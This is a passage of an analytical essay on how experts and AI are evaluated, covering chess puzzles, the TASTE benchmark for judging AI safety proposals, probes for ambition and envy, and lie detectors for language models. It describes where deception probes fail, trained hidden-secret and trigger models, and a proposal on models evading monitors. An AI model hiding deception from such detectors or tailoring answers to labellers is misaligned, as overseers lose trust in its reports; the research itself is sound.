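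A bigger gap is that the grandmasters had no control group, while the student network had training on random positions as a control. The grandmasters may have improved as much after studying any dozen of AlphaZero's moves, or after getting used to the format. General learning from strong programs does happen. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues found that human Go players had improved because of superhuman programs' creative moves. Even the student network's learning was partly general, since studying one concept's prototypes also made it better at random positions.

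The players may also have learned to distrust the obvious move. They got three quarters of the first puzzles wrong, then saw that the answer was often a quiet or strange-looking move, which would suggest that the obvious move in the next batch was probably a mistake. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that they may have primed the players in this way, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for hidden ideas. Priming could equally help top players more, because a world champion who learns that every puzzle has a hidden idea is better placed than most people to find it.

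The Lichess post also gives reason to doubt that the grandmasters lacked the concepts. Its author thinks that people often see the right idea but reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later. The bishop puzzle fits this explanation well, because provoking a weakness is a familiar idea, but it works here because of a particular queen sacrifice that a player has to calculate. If the post is right, the puzzles measured calculation more than knowledge, and the second phase may have taught the players which lines to calculate further.

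### A better experiment

The most useful change would be to teach different players different concepts, for example concept A to half of them and concept B to the other half, and then test everyone on new puzzles of both kinds. Players who had learned the concept they studied should improve more on its puzzles, while those who had merely learned to distrust the obvious move would improve equally on both kinds. Half of each group should also get the two batches of puzzles in the opposite order, so that better scores on an easier batch aren't mistaken for learning.

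In some of the test positions, the obvious move should be correct, to catch players who have started seeing sacrifices everywhere. Others could come from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares and so makes memorised openings useless. Lomasov and colleagues have collected 240 such positions, labelled by strong players, to test whether a network's concepts go beyond familiar patterns. These positions could be used to test people's concepts in the same way.

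A further group should study AlphaZero's moves in random positions. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used a similar control when they taught online workers two basic chess tactics. Some workers got no explanation of the recommended moves, some got a useful one (for example, that a pawn was attacking the king and a rook at once), and some got an empty one (for example, that the move was "the most advantageous"). The researchers argue that nearly any explanation, good or bad, makes people more satisfied. The grandmasters' compliments are therefore weak evidence that they learned anything. Their remarks about particular moves are more informative.

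The study would also need more people. If the concept's own examples raised scores by 15 percentage points more than random positions did, and each player solved 12 puzzles before and 12 after, the study would need roughly 28 players per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is 56 players in total, which is more than the number of world champions. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes an hour-long experiment with 20 players recruited through local chess clubs, so recruiting enough club players is feasible, but they may not be strong enough to learn the concepts AlphaZero discovered last. Grandmasters who haven't been world champions would be a reasonable compromise.

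A separate engine could improve the scoring with less effort by estimating how much worse each answer is than the best move. Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, but a player who finds an equally strong alternative shouldn't lose a point for it. AlphaZero's preferences are partly accidental. McGrath and colleagues trained it several times and compared its replies to a common opening, the Ruy Lopez. One run gave 93% of its probability to one reply and another gave 89% to a different reply, though many experts consider the two equally good.

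Chess suits this method unusually well because it has an engine that plays better than anyone taking the test. The engine can mark answers that no human examiner could, for as many new positions as the researchers want. Chess players are also used to learning from puzzles. Something similar might work in prostate cancer, where a pathologist could study the tissue that a model rates as dangerous and then try to predict recurrence in patients whose records show whether the cancer returned. For plus disease, only the ophthalmologists whose judgement is in question could mark the second test.

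## Research judgement: choosing between AI safety proposals

AlphaZero could mark the grandmasters' answers because it plays better than they do. Researchers have to choose between proposals all the time, but nobody has an equivalent of AlphaZero to mark their choices. The Anthropic Fellows Program, for example, puts two people on a safety project for four months, with a computing budget of $15,000 a month. A badly chosen project wastes eight person-months of work and up to $60,000 of computing.

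AI models may soon help choose between safety proposals. If AI speeds up its own development, people may have to automate safety research to keep pace, and an automated researcher with poor judgement would quickly carry out pointless projects. The results of its choices come too late to test that judgement. A project takes months, nobody runs the rejected proposal for comparison, and whether the work makes future AI systems safer depends on systems that don't exist yet.

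Baig and colleagues therefore tested models against researchers' opinions, in a benchmark called TASTE (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation).

### Ten researchers, alone and then in pairs

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the proposals. It took 93 real proposals from the Fellows Program, worked out what question might have prompted each, and wrote new proposals to answer those questions. Baig and colleagues kept 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal is to study whether a model trying to evade its monitors could learn anything useful from watching them, such as how long their checks take.

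Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them judged each set of three proposals. They first worked alone, spending about six minutes on each proposal. Then they split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores. They also rated their confidence for each set as weak, medium or strong.

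To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Tossing a coin would give 50%. Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion, and only the judgements that researchers then felt sure of did clearly better than chance.

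The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its standard error is about six percentage points, and the rise from 59% to 68% is only about one standard error. It is also the highest of six figures, so it is probably a little too high. However, all seven researchers who gave confident judgements after discussion agreed with outsiders more often on those judgements than on their solo ones, though some contributed only two or three comparisons.

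Discussion could have raised agreement artificially by spreading one person's view. If a persuasive researcher wins over her partner, the two will agree whether or not she is right. Comparing each researcher only with the other pair mostly prevents this from inflating the 68%, because the persuasive researcher never talked to them about those proposals. (She may have talked to them about others, and they may have picked up her general outlook.)

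Discussion may instead have worked by changing who felt confident. A researcher whose partner disagrees will probably feel less sure, so the judgements that stay confident will tend to be those both partners share. Baig and colleagues tested a related idea by averaging the partners' original scores, which gave 57% agreement, and concluded that talking adds something that averaging doesn't. A closer test would keep only the confident solo judgements that the partner already agreed with before they spoke. If those also matched the other pair 68% of the time, the hour of discussion would be unnecessary.

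### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and identified 129 disagreements. The last column below sorts their causes by the kind of disagreement involved:

| Main cause | Share | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Noise |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Noise |
| One didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Missing information |
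| They expected different experimental results | 23% | Different forecasts |
| They weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently | 21% | Different concepts |
| It was unclear how well a proposal answered its question | 5% | Different concepts, or noise |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

A language model, Claude Fable 5, drew up the categories and sorted the disagreements into them, so these percentages also deserve some caution.

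Nearly a third of the disagreements come from noise or missing information, which a short conversation can fix. Disagreements are harder to resolve when researchers give different weights to the same criteria. In one discussion, a researcher preferred a simple project that would check whether jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) leave traces in the model, because she saw it as a foundational first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred another proposal. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings. Averaging their scores would not make sense because they were judging the proposals by different standards.

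The largest category, different expectations, doesn't arise in the same way with X-rays. Two researchers may agree that a good project produces a technique that will still work on new models, but disagree about whether a particular technique will. They share a concept but make different predictions, so an experiment could show that one of them was wrong.

### From 135 proposals to 92 pairs

To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores after discussion. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. They also capped how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. In 74 of these, the two proposals came from different questions.

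Often no other suitable researcher had scored both proposals in such a pair, so Baig and colleagues estimated human agreement by simulation. For each proposal, they randomly picked one of the two researchers who had scored it in the other discussion pair. They then counted the proposal with the higher score as preferred.

Suppose the labeller prefers proposal A to proposal B. The two outside scores are 4 and 2 for A, and 3 and 2 for B. Taking one score from each proposal gives four possible comparisons. Two of them (4 against 3 and 4 against 2) support the labeller, one (2 against 3) contradicts her, and one (2 against 2) is a tie, which doesn't count, so she matches the outside scores in two out of three. Over the 85 pairs with an outside preference, the labels matched it 77% of the time.

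The method probably underestimates agreement because it mixes scores from people with different scales. Everybody might prefer A, but if a strict researcher gives it a 2 and a lenient one gives B a 3, the simulation records a disagreement. Baig and colleagues also report a more conventional figure, which uses only the 50 of the 92 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. That figure is higher, at 83%, as expected when each comparison uses one person's scale. But the six-point difference amounts to only three of the 50 pairs, so it could also be chance.

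Three of the ten researchers supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of those three supplied 38. Four supplied none. The outside scores came from a wider group, but the test mainly measures how well a model matches the judgement of three people.

Four proposals also have a lot of influence on human agreement. Each appears in ten pairs, and without those 40 pairs, agreement on the remaining 52 falls to about 70%.

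### What a perfect judge would score

The ceiling formula converts 77% agreement to 87% accuracy, so a perfect judge would match 87% of the labels. But the formula assumes that each pair has a true answer, that the labeller and her colleagues are equally accurate, and that their errors are independent.

Equal accuracy is doubtful here. The labellers were sure of their answers and saw a large difference, while the colleagues who checked them could have had any level of confidence. If the labeller is right with probability $p_L$ and the simulated colleague with probability $p_C$, then

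$$2a - 1 = (2p_L - 1)(2p_C - 1)$$

If $a = 0.77$ and the labellers are right 95% of the time, then the colleagues are right 80% of the time and a perfect judge would score 95%. If the labellers are right only 80% of the time, then the colleagues are right 95% of the time and a perfect judge would score 80%. Agreement is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them, although the confidence filter makes the first more plausible.

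The researchers came from two organisations, the MATS fellowship and the Constellation research centre, and may have the same blind spots about which topics are promising. Any errors they share would limit how well their judgements can serve as a standard for checking the model.

Where researchers differ over what makes a project good, there may be no true answer. The 77% is then partly the chance that a colleague has the same taste, and a model could beat any ceiling by learning the labeller's preferences. Some models tried to do this when Baig and colleagues showed them examples of the researchers' earlier scores. One described a researcher as "a conservative scorer who clusters at 3" and went through the techniques she tended to like. Baig and colleagues call this overfitting. It is a sensible way to match her labels, but it doesn't help someone decide which project to fund.

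### How the models did

The best of 19 models, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst matched 41%. If all 19 had guessed at random on the 92 pairs, we would expect almost exactly that range. The models' answers aren't independent of one another, as random guesses would be, but the ranking is still mostly meaningless.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it was the only model to improve with effort in both formats that Baig and colleagues tried. None of the later models tested beat it. Kimi K3 came closest, at 59%, while Opus 5 scored 51%.

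The models in the main test saw the researchers' scoring instructions, or *rubric*. Baig and colleagues also tried leaving the rubric out and adding examples:

| | Neither | Rubric | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 46% | 60% | 54% | 59% |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 58% | 59% | 65% | 66% |
| Opus 4.8 | 40% | 55% | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 46% | 48% | 53% | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 46% | 51% | 35% | 41% |

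The rubric helped most models, while examples helped some and hurt others. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about ten points.

Some of the failures have little to do with judging research. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed the answers of one model, Qwen3.7-Max, by 25 percentage points on average, though asking again in the same order changed them by 16. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes the order bias but not the model's unreliability.

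Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, against the rubric's instructions. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on pairs of proposals from different questions, but only 31% on pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised its same-question score to 47%. There are only 18 same-question pairs, but hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on them by an average of 17 points.

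Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' overall preferences closely followed their judgements of importance, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.83, but those judgements barely predicted the researchers' labels. Their judgements of novelty did predict the labels, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but had almost no connection with their overall preferences.

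If the novelty ratings follow bell curves, picking the proposal that a model rates as more novel would match roughly 65% to 72% of the labels, more than Fable 5 matched using its full judgement. This rule was found after the fact on 92 overlapping pairs, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Still, the models' ratings seem to contain useful information about the researchers' preferences that the models didn't use when choosing, a possibility that a successful probe can never rule out.

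### Easy pairs, and pairs that a model had already sorted

The filters select for easy cases. Most of the researchers' scores were 2s and 3s, and the benchmark excludes pairs with a 2 and a 3. People who select projects mostly need help choosing between decent proposals of similar quality, so a model that reached 77% on TASTE might still not help them. But the filtering is no excuse for a low score, since the models had trouble with pairs that at least one researcher found clear.

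The way the proposals were selected, by contrast, may have lowered models' scores. Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in batches of four and kept the one it rated highest in each batch, and later stages filtered them again. This removed many of the differences in quality that Opus 4.6 could detect, so the remaining differences were disproportionately ones it couldn't detect, and similar models probably miss similar differences. Opus 4.6 itself scored 45%. The seven borderline eyes posed the same problem, except that here a model being tested helped choose the cases. Models might do better on a mixture of proposals that no model had filtered.

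The comparison also makes people look better than it should, because the 77% comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, confident researchers who saw a gap of at least two points agreed with outsiders on 59% of comparisons between proposals from different questions and 46% of those from the same question. These figures aren't a fair baseline either, because the labels were noisier at that stage. Baig and colleagues could get a fair baseline from their existing data by scoring each researcher's solo judgements against the final labels of people in the other pair.

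An informal trial suggests that the task is hard even for people who have thought about it. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a language model, picked the two they liked best, and slipped them into a real selection meeting for the Fellows Program. The selectors didn't notice that a model had written them, and ranked one 37th out of 74 and the other last.

### When the experiment gives the answer

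Other researchers have tried to replace opinion with results. TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite, has models rank finished papers and compares the ranking with how quickly the papers gathered citations. Citations record what happened after publication, but fashionable topics and well-known authors attract more of them, and they are themselves a sort of expert opinion. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature ending in 2025, then checked how closely these matched what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on concrete approaches. A model would lose points on this test for proposing a better idea than anyone published.

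Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured results directly. They gave models and human experts eight problems in AI development, such as choosing training data for a language model, and scored the solutions automatically. Each model or expert described an experiment, a separate AI agent ran it and reported back, and the model or expert then decided what to try next. Neither the models nor the experts wrote any code, which separates the choice of experiments from the skill of running them.

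Each attempt had 40 hours on one H100, a processor for training AI. The main measure is how much of that time somebody needs to reach a given score:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{hours the expert needs}}{\text{hours the model needs}}$$

If an expert takes 40 hours to reach her final score and a model reaches the same score in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and used the best human attempt at each problem for comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37.

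This measures speed more than the quality of the final result. A model gets no extra credit for how far it exceeds the expert's best score. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have kept doubling about every 14.6 months.

A model could easily be better than experts at TasteVal and no better than chance at TASTE. In TasteVal somebody else has chosen the problem, and a score comes back after each experiment. A researcher with a bad hunch loses a few hours, sees the number and tries something else. In TASTE the choice is which problem to work on, the model gets one look, and no score ever comes back. The two tests also used different reference standards, so a model could fail TASTE because its judgement is bad or because the labels are. (They tested different models as well. Opus 5.5 was not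 among the 19 that took TASTE.)

*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

Some safety proposals can also be tested against measured results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents the researchers' ideas to start from didn't improve the agents' results. If researchers' judgement doesn't help even on problems where it can be tested, their preferences may be a poor guide to what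 works on other problems, although eight hours is not long to develop a method.

These agents could improve a benchmark only after someone had decided it was worth improving. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) points out that people still have to choose the metrics, and that some questions are hard to turn into a metric, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

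Small automated experiments could still supply some of the answers that TASTE lacks. Where two researchers disagree because they expect different results, agents could run a small version of both projects to see who was right. Doing this for a few dozen pairs of projects would show whether confident researchers forecast better than hesitant ones, and so whether filtering for confidence selects better judgement or only more agreement. It would not settle the disagreement about the jailbreak project, because those two researchers differed over how much novelty matters.

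## Ambition, envy and deception: labelling mental states in language models

Judging a retina or a research proposal takes years of training, but nearly anybody can recognise an envious remark. People still disagree about borderline cases. A woman who wants her colleague's job may be envious, ambitious or both, and most of us couldn't say which facts would settle the question.

It is even less clear what these words mean for a language model, but overseers have good reason to want to use them. FAR.AI's deception team argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that without a way to detect deception, nobody can trust a test to reveal how a model is disposed to behave. Reading the model's answers more carefully helps only so much, because the answers themselves may be deceptive. A probe uses the model's activations instead, and it takes little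 enough compute to run on every reply.

### From a definition of ambition to a probe

Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, built probes for four concepts, including ambition and envy. They started each probe from a written definition. Ambition, for example, is defined as a character's wish to reach a goal, a result or a higher status through effort, skill or courage.

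The researchers drafted each definition and had a language model produce examples without showing it the draft. Each researcher then labelled the examples, guided by both the draft and intuition. When they noticed they were relying on something the draft left out, they added it. They stopped after two or three rounds. The final definition of ambition still doesn't quite match the everyday word, since it fits a man running for a bus, who wants to reach a result by effort but whom few people would call ambitious.

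GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was then given the definition and told to write pairs of sentences, one with ambition and one without. Both sentences had to imitate the structure of a sentence from an old book. In one source sentence, Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something. GPT-4o turned this into a sentence about Jake, who aims to reach a million followers, and another about Sarah, who needs her followers to see a post. Jake is labelled ambitious and Sarah is not, though Sarah's label is debatable.

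Four annotators then used the definitions to label 397 sentences for ambition and 500 for envy, marking any sentence they were unsure of as "borderline". Abdelwahab and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators and Fleiss' kappa for all four. Fleiss' kappa was 0.75 for both concepts. If "yes" and "no" were about equally common, two annotators disagreed on average on one sentence in eight, and the four were not unanimous on 19% to 25% of sentences.

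The annotators agreed with each other far more than ophthalmologists do about plus disease. But they were students, some of whom co-wrote the paper, and they all worked from the same written definition, so their agreement doesn't show that the definition captures ambition.

The researchers then kept a sentence only if its majority label would have stayed the same if anyone who had marked it as borderline had changed their mind. This left 360 sentences for ambition and 471 for envy. A sentence with a three-to-one vote could stay in if nobody had marked it as borderline, so the filter removed sentences more for hesitation than for disagreement.

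The researchers used the remaining sentences to check a machine labeller, which was GPT-4o again, with the same definition in its instructions. It matched the human labels on 98% of the ambition sentences and 93% of the envy sentences. The researchers had revised its instructions until it passed 90% on the hand-labelled sentences, so these scores probably overstate its accuracy slightly. It then relabelled every sentence GPT-4o had written. The researchers kept only pairs in which it labelled one sentence "yes" and the other "no", and removed pairs that used words like "ambitious" or "jealous". This left 11,854 sentences for ambition and 15,350 for envy.

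Finally, the researchers trained the probes, which reached about 92% accuracy for ambition and 95% for envy on Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the researchers shuffled the training labels, accuracy fell to around 50%, as it should.

By this stage, "ambition" means GPT-4o's reading of the definition, applied to sentences that GPT-4o wrote. The envy probe disagreed with the machine labeller on 5% of sentences, and the labeller had disagreed with people on 7%. If the labeller was equally reliable on the probe's sentences, the probe would agree with people on between 88% and 98% of them. The figure would be 88% if the two kinds of disagreement never fell on the same sentence, and 98% if the probe disagreed with the labeller only where the labeller disagreed with people.

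It is also unclear how specifically the ambition probe detects ambition. Llama first turns each word into a list of numbers, before relating the words to each other. A probe given only the average of these lists got 87% right, so the choice of words is enough to classify most of the sentences. GPT-4o's instructions help to explain this. It was told to write "yes" sentences in which ambition was obvious, and "no" sentences with no connection to ambition, not even its opposite. The "no" sentences were therefore not supposed to include, for example, someone turning down a promotion. A probe that detected the topic of achievement might do just as well.

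The researchers have some evidence that the probe isn't simply counting words. They wrote 50 stories of 32 sentences each, with ambition appearing in only two sentences per story. Averaged over the stories, the output of a probe reading the latest word rose during those two sentences and fell afterwards, while a probe reading the average of all the words so far did not show this pattern. But the other 30 sentences again had to be irrelevant to ambition, so this test can't show whether the probe detects the concept or the topic either.

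The definition is also about a *character*, so the probe should activate when a model reads *Macbeth*. That would show the model is thinking about ambition, but an overseer who worries that a model wants power needs to know whether the model itself is ambitious.

### What happens when the hard cases go

Dropping doubtful cases is a reasonable way to get labels people can trust, and TASTE did something similar with research proposals. But it is a mistake to read the resulting score as the accuracy to expect in use.

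Suppose a probe will meet 1,000 passages of real text, of which 800 are clear and 200 are borderline. Take the majority vote of a large panel as the right answer for all of them, and compare two probes:

| | Clear cases | Borderline cases | All 1,000 | Score after dropping borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 95% | 60% | 88% | 95% |
| Probe B | 94% | 80% | 91% | 94% |

Probe A gets 760 clear cases and 120 borderline ones right, or 880 out of 1,000. Dropping the borderline cases raises its score from 88% to 95%, although the probe is the same and will make just as many mistakes on real text. The filtered test also ranks the probes in the wrong order, so anyone relying on it would pick A, which makes 32 more mistakes per thousand passages than the other probe.

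A majority vote on a borderline case is weak evidence of the correct label, so it's fair to argue that a probe shouldn't be penalized for disagreeing with it. But a monitor will still have to handle borderline cases. Reporting separate scores for clear and borderline cases would let readers decide how much the borderline score matters.

In the ambition study, the annotators' filter probably raised the machine labeller's score only modestly. Even if the labeller had got only half of the 37 dropped ambition sentences right, its score would have fallen from 98% to about 94%. On the same assumption, its envy score would have fallen from 93% to just over 90%. The dropped sentences were never part of the probe's test, which lost its hard cases because GPT-4o was instructed to avoid writing them and the researchers discarded any pair whose two sentences got the same label.

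A better test would take little extra work. Abdelwahab and colleagues have 30,000 passages from real books, which they used only as templates. Researchers could ask people to label a few hundred of them, then run the probe on the passages the labellers disagree about.

### What a deception label requires

A reader can usually identify envy from the text, as when a woman scrolls through a rival's flawless photographs, shuts her laptop and suppresses a sigh. But a reader cannot tell from the sentence "I don't know" whether it is a lie. That depends on what the speaker knows, and whether the sentence is deceptive also depends on what the speaker wants.

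*Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), is a leading attempt to detect this from a model's activations. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), describes the method. The training data are factual statements, each following an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive. The researchers cut the last five words off each statement and trained the probe on the activations just before the cut. They average the probe's score over a whole reply and set the threshold so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests are flagged.

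The reported detection rate on a test set of role-played deception was at least 96%. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which calculated the cut-off from individual words instead of whole replies. With the mistake corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies. Since it caught fewer lies, the cut-off must have gone up, so the original one presumably flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies. If one reply in a thousand is a lie, a detector that catches 73.2% of lies and flags 1% of ordinary replies raises about 14 false alarms for every lie it catches.

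Both percentages depend on the test set's labels being right. Chughtai later wrote a critique of such labels with Smith and Nanda, much of it about role-play. In one common test, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which gets an illegal tip, may trade on it, and then has to explain itself to its boss. If Alpha denies having had a tip, one character has lied to another, but it is much less clear that the model has tried to deceive anybody.

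Smith and colleagues give an example in which the model is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured him that all was well, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a novel. When the researchers asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in the test, it very often guessed an AI researcher. If the model was treating the scene as fiction, its answer to the President may not have been a lie, just as an actor who says false things on stage is not lying to the audience.

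A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba, they found it very hard to persuade the model otherwise, although it dropped its other characters almost every time they told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini really believed it was Qwen, then "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but the usual labelling rule would call it a lie because the same model gives a different answer elsewhere.

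Observers can often infer an animal's belief from its actions because they can guess its desire. A dog that creeps towards an unattended plate wants the food, and presumably believes that nobody is watching. Observers of a language model know neither its desire nor its belief. A chatbot acts only through its words, so they also can't compare what it says with what it does.

### Making lies to order

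One way around these difficulties is to tell the model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a typical rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. This makes it fairly easy to establish what the model believes, but it assumes that obeying an instruction to say something false looks the same inside the model as deciding to mislead someone.

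*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tests five probes for detecting deception. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so guessing would give 0.5. Three probes scored 1.0 on the kind of data they were trained on. Four scored above 0.95 on a new set in which the honest and deceptive replies were identical and only the instructions differed. On role-played lies, where the replies differed, the best probe scored 0.706. This is what one would expect if the probes had learned to detect the instruction rather than the deception.

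*Rift* (2026) reports a more hopeful result. A probe trained on one family of models detected deception in two others, and the signal carried over between languages, even after the researchers padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones. But these lies were also prompted, so the shared signal may represent the request to lie rather than deception itself.

A second reply is to train a model to keep a secret, so that the researchers know what it is hiding. In 2024 Anthropic reported probes with an AUROC above 0.99 on models trained to misbehave when shown a trigger. This approach assumes that training gives the model a belief that it then conceals. Smith and colleagues think such a model may only be acting on reflex, like the dog that whines to be let out.

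Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them believed what they were supposedly hiding. They then trained 13 of their own. One, for instance, takes the user to be a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When someone asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes *je suis allée*, with the feminine ending. The researchers also kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They tested three detectors that don't read this reasoning:

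| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted lies | Balanced accuracy: trained secrets | AUROC: prompted lies | AUROC: trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| A probe read while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| A classifier using answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so 0.5 is again no better than guessing. The 2025 probe scored barely above that, at 0.52, but its AUROC of 0.75 means it still ranked a lie above an honest answer three times out of four. As with plus disease, the ranking held up better than the cut-off. Ophthalmologists can look at more eyes to choose a new cut-off, but an overseer would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

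Training may not have caused that probe's failure. When the researchers only told an ordinary model to keep the gender secret, the probe's balanced accuracy was 0.5. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in the same prompted setting, so training does seem to have made that probe less accurate.

Another language model that read the reasoning did best on the trained secrets, at 0.82. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers had thrown out every lie whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid, because proving that a model is lying requires some way of detecting the lie. The test set can therefore contain only lies that somebody already knows how to detect.

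A third reply is to score behaviour instead of intent. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), the source of the secret agent, asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then applies pressure and checks whether it contradicts itself. This assumes that the belief stays the same when the prompt changes, which the Qwen experiment puts in doubt.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples in roughly this way, from 12 kinds of situation. They then had GPT-5 review the labels and remove borderline cases, and about a quarter of the labels changed. They instructed GPT-5 not to infer intent, but also listed "deliberately" leaving out important information as a form of lying. To check GPT-5's work, one human annotator reviewed five to ten examples per category.

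The detectors in this study were whole models retrained to answer "did you lie?" rather than probes, but they had the same problem. Their AUROC reached 0.95 on the kinds of lie they were trained on, but only 0.70 to 0.75 on others. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another kind, while detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicts success better than their categories of lie do. They also suggest that some of the labels may be wrong for the reasons Smith and colleagues gave, so part of the failure may be due to the test.

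Behavioural labels also depend on the answer key. In one widely used dataset, a model counts as lying if it answers a dangerous question correctly without pressure but then incorrectly under pressure. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with 13% of the answers for replies labelled honest and 34% of the answers for replies labelled as lies.

### The same sentence, honest and dishonest

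One can test whether detectors learn surface features by holding those features fixed. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) does this with a set in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every "I don't know" gets an AUROC of 0.916 without examining the model's internals.

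The researchers picked out 78 lies and 112 honest denials that all read "I do not know the answer." They then tried detectors built by having the model play honest and deceptive characters and subtracting one set of average activations from the other. On these identical replies, their three main detectors of this kind did no better on Llama and Qwen than randomly chosen directions could, which suggests the detectors had been responding mostly to the wording.

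Al Zami and colleagues also built a detector without using any lies. They took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, and added the same denial as the model's reply to each. The difference between the average activations for the two sets should reflect whether the model knows the answer. This detector separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. The two sets of questions still differed in style, so the detector may partly detect the type of question.

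It also covers only half of the label, since a model may deny knowing an answer out of habit. No detector was reliable enough to use alone. The researchers compared six, with cut-offs that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each set, and none caught half of the lies on any model.

EleutherAI, a research group, came to similar conclusions about probes after a lie-detection competition in July 2026. Each of the five linear probes it tested scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. Its own entry, which led for most of the month, relied mainly on a small second model that answered each question independently and checked the tested model's claims. The group wonders how far this counts as lie detection, since it finds false statements without establishing what the tested model believed.

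Fact-checking works in these competitions because most of the lies are plain false claims. It would be less useful for an AI agent that reports on a week of research and leaves out a failed experiment, because every sentence in the report could be true. Before annotators could label the report, they would have to agree on how much an honest report must include.

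## Naming the features found inside language models

To build a probe for envy or deception, researchers start with the word and look for activations that match it. They can also start with a model's activations and use programs to extract thousands of *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to some pattern in the input. New features have only numbers, so a person or another model has to work out what each one responds to.

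The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to break a larger model's activations into simpler parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, used one for Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. At one layer, Gemma turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of 3,584 numbers, $x$. The autoencoder converts these into 16,384 features, $f$, and tries to rebuild the original list from them:

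$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

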